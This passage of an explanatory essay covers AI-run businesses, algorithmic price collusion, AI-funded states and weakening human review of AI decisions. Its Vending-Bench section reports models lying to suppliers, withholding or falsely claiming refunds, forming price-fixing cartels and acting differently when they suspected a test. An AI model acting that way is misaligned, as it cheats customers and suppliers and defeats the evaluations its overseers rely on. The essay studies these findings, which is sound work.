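The models' skill at selling carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But these people only chose between descriptions. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, and a real buyer could have returned the case or left a bad review. Nothing in the training punished such a lie, so the experiment shows what competition rewards when nobody checks the sellers' claims. El and Zou accept that feedback from real users might reduce the problem. They also found that OpenAI's service blocked them from training a model on election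 material but had no comparable block on sales material.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, tests how models behave when they run a whole business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance.

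Early models could barely keep a business open. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version of the test, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, announced by email that the business had closed, and then complained about the fees it still had to pay. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515.

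Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. According to the website Claude World, it listed not paying refunds in its review of the year as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It told one supplier that it bought only from them, at more than 500 units a month, and got a 40 percent price cut, although it was also buying from others. When it ran a machine alongside three other models, it recruited all of them into a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly, including by lying about having paid refunds.

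Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, behaved better. Andon Labs found no deception of this kind, and the model fixed prices less often than its predecessors, though in one case it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also earned less than Opus 4.7. Greater honesty may have weakened its bargaining, since it accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did. But honesty does not explain why it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, or why it often left its machine mostly empty.

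The improvement may not have lasted. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next Claude model, Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

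Fable 5 colluded but still finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to fix prices. A cartel works badly if one seller stays out, because customers can buy from that seller instead.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among three newer models in September, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments to avoid paying for or returning the extra goods. Training a model only to avoid cartels would not have addressed this behaviour. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235.

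Some commentators consider the test unfair because a person can bluff in a board game and still be honest at work. Others reply that an honest model should not lie for money even in a simulation. The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, recalled details from the paper describing the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

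The scores therefore reflect both business skill and how models behave when they suspect a test. A model that cheats only simulated customers may worry a company less, but it could cheat real ones if it mistook a real shop for a simulation.

Good results on this test do not guarantee skill at a related task either. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on managing a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit cost money. Four of them did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules.

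### Shops with real customers

Real shops run by AI have more often harmed their owners than their customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money overall.

Later that year Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led it to quote higher prices and more realistic delivery times.

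Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, to put pressure on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. Until an employee stepped in, they were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

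Anthropic suspects that training the office shop's models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. With the same goal of making money, one model gave away stock and another withheld refunds from simulated customers. But the shop used older models and its customers often tried to trick it, so this difference does not show that AI treats real customers better than simulated ones.

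Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a shop, and told it to make a profit. By September 2026 Luna had $60,000 left and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter saw no other customers when visiting on a weekday afternoon.

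Luna was not a ruthless employer. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its records. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had sold $5,700 of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent obtained permits and hired staff, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some of the spending was for setup, so the first month's figures overstate the café's ongoing losses.

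In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent their own businesses and try to earn real money. Eight of these businesses, including one offering same-day printing of funeral programmes, had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503.

An ordinary owner would probably have closed these businesses or replaced the agents by now, but Andon Labs keeps some open to learn from them. Competition should remove this kind of failure because customers can easily avoid a shop that sells nothing they want, but they have less protection when every shop raises its prices at once.

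### How two programs can raise prices without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations each use software to choose a high or low price every day. Each station earns $600 a day if both charge the high price and $400 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it attracts most drivers and earns $800, while the other earns $100. The programs have access to each other's prices but cannot exchange messages.

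1. Each program tries both prices and keeps an estimate of the profit that follows each choice, including profit on later days.
2. One program cuts its price while its rival's is high. It earns $800 that day.
3. The rival has learned that a low price earns more than a high one when the other station is cheap, so it also cuts. Both now earn $400 a day.
4. Over five days, the first program has earned $800 once and $400 four times, or $2,400. Five days at the high price would have earned it $3,000. Its estimate of the value of a price cut falls.

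If both programs learn this, and also learn to return to the high price after a price war, they can settle at the high price. Drivers then pay more, even though nobody told the programs to cooperate. This is another repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome depends on the programs giving weight to future profit, because a program that considered only today's profit would always choose the low price.

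Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can collude to keep prices high. In their simulations, two programs typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. A firm that would earn $100 under competition and $150 under perfect collusion would therefore earn $135 to $145. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

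Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far more than a shop could realistically run as experiments, though a company could train its software in a simulation first. The gains also shrank as the number of competitors grew. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such high prices depends on the timing of decisions and on what the programs can observe.

Language models can reach high prices much faster because they already have a good deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models set prices in a simulated market, and prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more. The models' written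 plans also included concerns about starting price wars. A company could therefore raise prices through a harmless-looking instruction without intending to collude.

Firms can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* describes earlier simulations in which AI-run firms came to specialise in different goods, even without communicating directly. Each firm then faced less competition in its own speciality.

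The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent or faster price changes. In the 2020 version of the study, profit margins in areas with two competing stations rose by 28 percent if both had adopted the software, but did not change if only one had. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that increase would be a little over 2 cents.

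The increase began about a year after both stations adopted the software, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned to avoid price wars. But the researchers could not inspect the programs and may have misclassified some stations. The study is good evidence that pricing software can make drivers pay more. It doesn't suggest that station owners lost control, since they received the extra profit and could still change the software or turn it off.

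### What competition law can reach

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids firms from agreeing on prices but allows them to charge high prices that each has chosen independently. An agreement is still illegal if software carries it out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals and writing code to carry out the plan.

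A shared system can also count as evidence of coordination. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking platform that had capped discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the cap could be liable unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used competing landlords' private data to help them raise rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends rents, and to train its models on private data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. These terms limit what competing landlords can learn about one another through the software, but separate pricing programs can still learn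 to keep prices high by tracking public prices.

If real companies' agents proposed cartels by email, as the models did in Andon Labs' tests, they would leave investigators a written record, making them easier to prosecute than the petrol stations. But if a regulator punished only such messages, that might encourage firms to use agents that coordinate without sending any.

Courts could hold firms responsible for the effects of their pricing software, but they would need to distinguish collusion from legitimate pricing. A petrol station, for example, may charge more because costs or demand rose. Testing the software in a simulation might help. An investigator could have a simulated rival cut its price and see whether the software responded with cuts that made sense only as punishment.

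### Measuring whether owners keep control

Even a model that runs a vending machine profitably and dishonestly provides little evidence about marginalisation, because the test ends after a year and the developers can replace the model. Lies and high prices transfer money from customers or suppliers to owners, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether people can still change what businesses do once interfering is costly and people no longer understand the businesses.

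In a more direct experiment, people would own AI-run firms that competed for several months with real money at stake. Researchers would require a randomly chosen group of owners to approve large decisions and let the others leave those decisions to the software. They would also plant problems in the accounts, such as unpaid refunds, and record how many owners noticed them, how long it took, and how much profit the owners lost by correcting them. To measure the effect of competition, the researchers would give some firms one rival and others ten.

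Near the end, every owner would tell their firm to change its goal, for example to stop expanding and pay out its cash. Researchers could then measure how much of it reached the owners. They would also switch off the AI in some firms and see whether the staff could keep serving customers.

If closely supervised firms kept up with their rivals and the owners got their money, the experiment would support the view that markets will keep people in charge. The case for marginalisation would be stronger if supervised firms lost most of their customers, or if owners who gave a clear order could not get the software to carry it out. Researchers would also need to record who owned the successful firms, since a few owners could keep full control while everyone else lost influence.

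## Whether states would still answer to citizens they do not need

Owners who keep full control of automated firms still have to obey the state. A government could tax their profits, give everyone an income and forbid the most harmful uses of AI. Whether it would depends on why governments serve their people now. One explanation is that governments need their people.

### What states need people for

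The sociologist Charles Tilly gave a well-known historical version of this explanation in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers, who were often at war or preparing for it, needed money from merchants and landowners, who could hide it or refuse to pay. Later, rulers also needed soldiers from the whole population. Force alone brought in too little, so rulers bargained, and these bargains helped produce parliaments, courts and eventually pensions. Wiens, Poast and Clark describe why such bargains last in *The Political Resource Curse*. People who can move their wealth abroad or off the books will pay willingly only if they trust the ruler's promises, and institutions that can punish a ruler make those promises believable.

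Taxes have not led to representation everywhere. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxpayers in the Middle East had demanded a say in how governments spent their money. Harsh taxes there caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to AI. People pay taxes on their wages, keep the economy running, carry out the government's decisions as officials, and enforce them as soldiers and police. AI could provide the revenue and do this work instead. Most of the influence that people would lose is implicit, and it matters most in a crisis. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated troops might have followed the order. AI could also help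 governments watch people and shape their opinions, which would make opposition harder to organise.

Duvenaud thinks competition between states did more than moral progress to spread democracy, because countries that educated their people and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. If machines replaced people as workers and soldiers, democracies would lose that advantage.

### A ruler who lives on AI revenue

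*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes the incentives of a government that gets its money from AI. It gives two reasons for powerful organisations to care about ordinary people: people bring in money, and people can affect who stays in power. AI would weaken the financial reason first.

Suppose it costs a government $20,000 to train a nurse, and the training raises her lifetime earnings by $100,000. If the government takes 30 percent in tax, it gets $30,000 back and gains $10,000. If competition from AI means that the training raises her earnings by only $10,000, the government gets back $3,000 and loses $17,000. Drago and Laine's argument then runs roughly as follows:

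1. AI does most jobs for less than a person would cost, so wages fall and education no longer raises them much.
2. Income tax receipts shrink, and the government comes to rely on taxing companies that make or use AI.
3. It can raise more revenue by helping those companies to get land, electricity and chips than by building schools.
4. Rival governments are also investing in AI, so a country that taxes it to pay everyone a generous income could fall behind.
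5. People without wages have little money for politics and no work to withhold. Automated surveillance and weapons also make a revolt less likely to succeed.

Drago and Laine respond to the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They agree that parents might, but argue that parents without wages could not pay the teachers and that the state would no longer profit from paying them.

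Some writers compare a future in which states do not need their citizens with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and undemocratic governments. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Long wars also helped keep them poor, so Congo alone is weak evidence that governments neglect citizens they do not need.

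Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with oil spend money on their people when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had come to power during an armed rebellion. A ruler who does not need his people's taxes can therefore still have reason to serve them if he fears them. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can return to repression once the threat has passed, and that AI would make the threat easier to detect and defeat.

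### What oil has done to governments

Researchers can test part of this argument on oil states, because oil can fund a government while employing few people. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to become less democratic. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the estimated loss was 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

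Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Ross expected this, because farming employs many people and most of the money from it goes to them rather than to the state.

He tested three explanations for the effect of oil. Governments with oil money might tax people lightly and buy their support, they might spend more on repression, or their countries might grow rich without the education and specialised jobs that usually help people to organise. He found that governments which raised more of their revenue from taxes tended to be more democratic. But allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, so taxes seem to explain only a small part of it. His measure combined taxes on company profits with taxes on people's incomes, so it would not distinguish a state that taxed only a few AI companies from a normal taxpaying democracy. The result therefore does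 not show what would happen if company taxes replaced taxes on wages.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Sweden, but it might have been even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own pasts, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no general tendency for resources to make them less democratic. Ross had already reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he made this kind of comparison.

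Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or imposed new contracts, and the money began to reach rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The effect appeared even when they compared each country with its own past.

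Other researchers have narrowed down where the curse applies. Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. In *A two-step theory and test of the oil curse*, Houle (2017) argues that oil has mixed effects on whether an autocracy falls but makes a democracy less likely to replace it.

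Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some new democracies elsewhere to last. Mexico and Indonesia produced a lot of oil and still became democratic at the end of the last century. Ross had also found that allowing for the special character of the Arabian Peninsula made the effect about 60 percent smaller, though it did not disappear.

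There is fairly good evidence that oil revenue helps existing autocrats stay in power, at least since about 1980 and in some regions, but much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

AI's effect on whether states answer to their citizens depends partly on who receives the profits. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, found that the resource curse comes from changes in government revenue, not from resource income as such. This fits Andersen and Ross's history, in which oil did little to keep autocrats in power when foreign companies kept the profits. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will not resemble oil states, though the companies' owners may become very powerful. If governments tax those profits heavily to support people without jobs, they will protect people's incomes but become more like oil states.

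AI revenue also differs from oil revenue because AI companies can move their profits, and often their data centres, to another country, whereas an oil field stays where it is. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would have to keep them willing to pay. By Tilly's reasoning, it would bargain with the companies' owners instead of the public.

### Whether today's democracies resemble Norway

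When prospectors found oil in Norway in the 1960s, the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. According to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, it also had a capable civil service with little corruption, a working legal system and a press that scrutinised both. Norway put much of the oil money into a public wealth fund, which has grown to more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Ross saw no sign that oil had damaged democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

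Drago and Laine regard strong institutions as the main reason for Norway's success. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to prove this. Norway was also richer and more peaceful, for example. Ross's model suggests that wealth helps. It predicts that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Wiens and colleagues' study, which does not rely on comparing two countries, supports the view that democracies that exist before the money arrives usually survive it.

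Most rich democracies resemble Norway before oil. They have contested elections, independent courts and professional civil services, and AI does not yet provide much of their revenue. That is a good reason to doubt that AI revenue alone would turn them into autocracies. Drago and Laine are less confident because, by one widely used measure, global freedom had declined for 19 consecutive years by 2024. A country whose courts and press have weakened before AI revenue arrives will have less protection than Norway had.

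Norway is a limited guide to what happens when a state stops needing its people. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still staff the country's hospitals, ministries and army. Even in Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75 percent of revenue, the state needs people to run its offices and guard its palaces. Oil therefore replaces only revenue, one of the four things that people provide, and there is not yet an example of a country where machines have replaced all four.

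The evidence is more discouraging for people who already live under autocracy. Their rulers could use AI revenue as others have used oil revenue, to avoid the bargains that might have led to democracy. Oil autocrats have some reason to diversify because their oil will run out, but an autocrat with AI revenue would face no such deadline.

### Replacing the tax on work

In the average country of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. Most of the income tax falls on wages, though some falls on dividends and rent. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022.

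A large fall in the labour share would reduce government revenue, but by a manageable amount. Suppose the share fell from 60 to 20 percent while total output, tax rates and other revenue stayed the same. For every $100 the government used to collect, personal income tax and social contributions would fall from $50 to about $17. Income from capital would double, raising corporate taxes from $11.50 to $23. With the other $38.50 unchanged, the government would collect about $78. It could make up the difference by taxing capital more. If AI made the whole economy about 28 percent larger, the government would not need to raise tax rates.

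Governments could not close the gap by taxing wages more heavily. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) work out the most that a government could raise from them, in a formula that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce:

highest revenue from wages, as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

Here e measures how much people cut back on taxable work when taxes take more of their pay. If e is 0.5, a government can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, and at most 18 percent when the labour share is 20 percent. To raise that 18 percent, it would have to tax wages at about 91 percent.

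Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, people earn much less from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments can tax what people buy. In the second, AI systems consume resources on a large scale as well as producing them, and governments have to decide how much of the machines' capital to take. Irwin and colleagues consider the second stage relevant only in the most extreme forecasts.

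A tax on consumption could fund the state without restoring people's bargaining power. Suppose the government pays an unemployed clerk $20,000 a year, she spends all of it, and a fifth of what she spends is tax. The government gets $4,000 back, but it would have $16,000 more if it paid her nothing, so it does not depend on her for money.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Under a 10 percent tax, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 worth of tokens a customer used. The cloud company that runs the model would check the count. If it could not do so from outside the model, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and if that failed, it would inspect the system directly.

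Countries would collect the tax where people use AI, not where companies host it, so a country with no large AI companies of its own could raise money from foreign ones, even if they had moved their profits to a tax haven. Unlike Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's automation tax, this tax would not require officials to work out which jobs a firm had automated.

But the proposal would tax only final consumption of AI, so as not to discourage businesses from investing in it. A person who paid for a chatbot would bear the tax, while an insurer that used the same model to replace its claims handlers would not. The tax would miss much of the automation that had reduced revenue from taxes on wages, and do little to make employers indifferent between people and machines. Taxing business use as well would raise more money but make AI more expensive throughout the economy.

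Irwin and colleagues acknowledge other problems. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the model and the language. Companies that run models on their own computers could escape the checks, and countries with leading AI companies might block the tax. Irwin and colleagues call mainly for research on these problems, but they also want governments to pass such taxes early, while those governments still have an incentive to protect their people. They cite oil states as a warning but exaggerate by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The argument for acting early does not rely on that claim, because governments that still depend on voters' work have more reason to design a tax in voters' interests than governments that no longer do.

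### Votes, courts and protest

Citizens also have power that does not come from their economic usefulness. Pensioners no longer work, but governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the link between taxes and representation matters much. Americans can vote without paying income tax, and he mentions the 2012 US presidential candidate Mitt Romney, who complained that 47 percent of Americans paid none and would vote for his opponent whatever happened.

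Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have influence because they could vote, strike, rebel or stop doing the work the system needs if governments ignored them. AI would weaken strikes directly. Pensioners are an imperfect precedent for citizens the state does not need, because they live among workers who expect to retire and would object if the state abandoned their parents.

Elections and court rulings also depend on people who carry them out. A president who lost an election but tried to stay in office would need officials to keep taking his orders and police to keep protesters away. If AI systems did those jobs, the outcome would depend on whether they obeyed the president or the courts. Systems built to follow court rulings might be harder to misuse than human police. Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work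 has no value, but sees this as another route to concentrated power.

People are already using legislatures and courts against AI companies. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

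On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

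A week later President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Earlier that month he had accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). That condition fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that competition between countries discourages restraint. But voters elected Trump and can elect a Congress that disagrees with him, so his opposition does not show that the government has stopped answering to citizens.

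The bill and the lawsuit show that people can still challenge AI companies through official channels, and that some will act before the harm they fear has happened, as Jedlička expects. They are weak evidence that such challenges succeed, because two members of Congress can introduce a bill that most of their colleagues oppose, and a nonprofit can lose its lawsuit. Both also respond mainly to fears about extremely capable AI, and a ban on superintelligence could still leave an insurer free to replace its staff with less capable software.

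The United States still depends on its people for taxes, work, administration and defence, so even a complete victory for Sanders or Public Citizen would not show that governments listen to citizens they do not need. Such a victory could still matter later if it produced rules that were hard to repeal. Better evidence would come from a country where taxes on wages had become a small part of government revenue. If its government still raised pensions, obeyed court rulings and restricted the AI companies that provided most of its revenue, that would show that votes have power even when citizens cannot threaten to withhold their work.

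## Whether people keep control of the decisions they delegate

Voters and owners can keep all their legal rights and still lose control if the people who act for them just approve whatever AI systems decide. Requiring a person to approve each decision may therefore not be enough to keep people in control.

Suppose one of the insurer's 100 remaining handlers opens a claim that the system recommends refusing. She can approve the refusal in a second, but to control the decision she has to understand why the system recommended it, which takes time, the full file and some experience of such claims. She also has to be free to disagree, and she isn't if her manager counts every disagreement against her. Finally, somebody has to be able to reverse the decision later. That is easy if the refusal only delayed a payment, but impossible if a patient missed an operation she needed last year. Similarly,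 the insurer's directors can order the system switched off only if someone can still price policies without it.

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) likewise calls oversight meaningful if a person's involvement improves the decisions, rather than being a formality or "symbolic gesture". It also lists a dozen assumptions that it considers too optimistic, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and are able to do the task. A reviewer who lacks that authority or ability may still be blamed when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

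### How review thins out

Suppose the handler works 480 minutes a day and reviews 40 files, which gives her 12 minutes for each. If the system doubles its output and nobody hires more reviewers, she has 80 files and 6 minutes for each. A careful reading takes 10 minutes, so she can read at most 48 files carefully and has to approve the rest without doing so. If 5 percent of the system's decisions are wrong and careful reading catches four-fifths of the mistakes, she used to miss two mistakes in a five-day week and now misses about two a day. Even if the system's error rate halved, she would still miss about one a day.

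*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called in June 2025 for AI to double their output. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that a colleague normally checks. Across the company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number per reviewer doubled.

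| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If reviewers had worked the same hours and tried to read everything, they would have had about 30 percent as much time per line as before.

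The share of code changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses hidden defects and code that has become hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit developers' spending on it.

This good result still carries a risk. If code that nobody has read works just as well, the company has no commercial reason to bring back careful review, and its staff may gradually stop understanding their own product.

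Public AI projects show less change overall. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the study weighted its results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' before they had such tools, so AI explains only part of the difference between the two groups.

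Some firms have dropped human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Where people still review code, AI assistance may not help them keep up. Developers in the same study's survey said it improved speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty.

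In other industries, the evidence that people are becoming supervisors is stronger than the evidence on how well they supervise. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, workers did fewer tasks themselves and oversaw more of them. Some customer service staff now monitor a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers. The study found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. Supervising machines can be a skilled and well-paid job, as it is in a nuclear power station, or hours of tedious checking. The researchers did their interviews between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, so most of their evidence is older than today's AI agents.

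People may also become worse at supervising AI the more they use it. In a 2026 position paper described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval, and that long reliance on automation can erode the skills they need to supervise it.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

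A required human approval can involve very little review, as a dispute over American health insurance shows. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large insurer, used software to check whether the test or treatment on each claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

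Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive procedures. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue.

If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors had the authority to refuse but not enough time to understand what they were signing. The software was also far simpler than today's AI. So review can become a formality even when a machine is easy to understand, if the company makes it quicker to sign a decision than to check it.

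### Decisions people hand over for themselves

People also delegate decisions in their private lives, where no employer decides how quickly they do so. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic at the time.

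The study calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, a woman who wants to save a forest might ask AI to write her comment on a building project, then submit text that does not express her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars still decides where to go.

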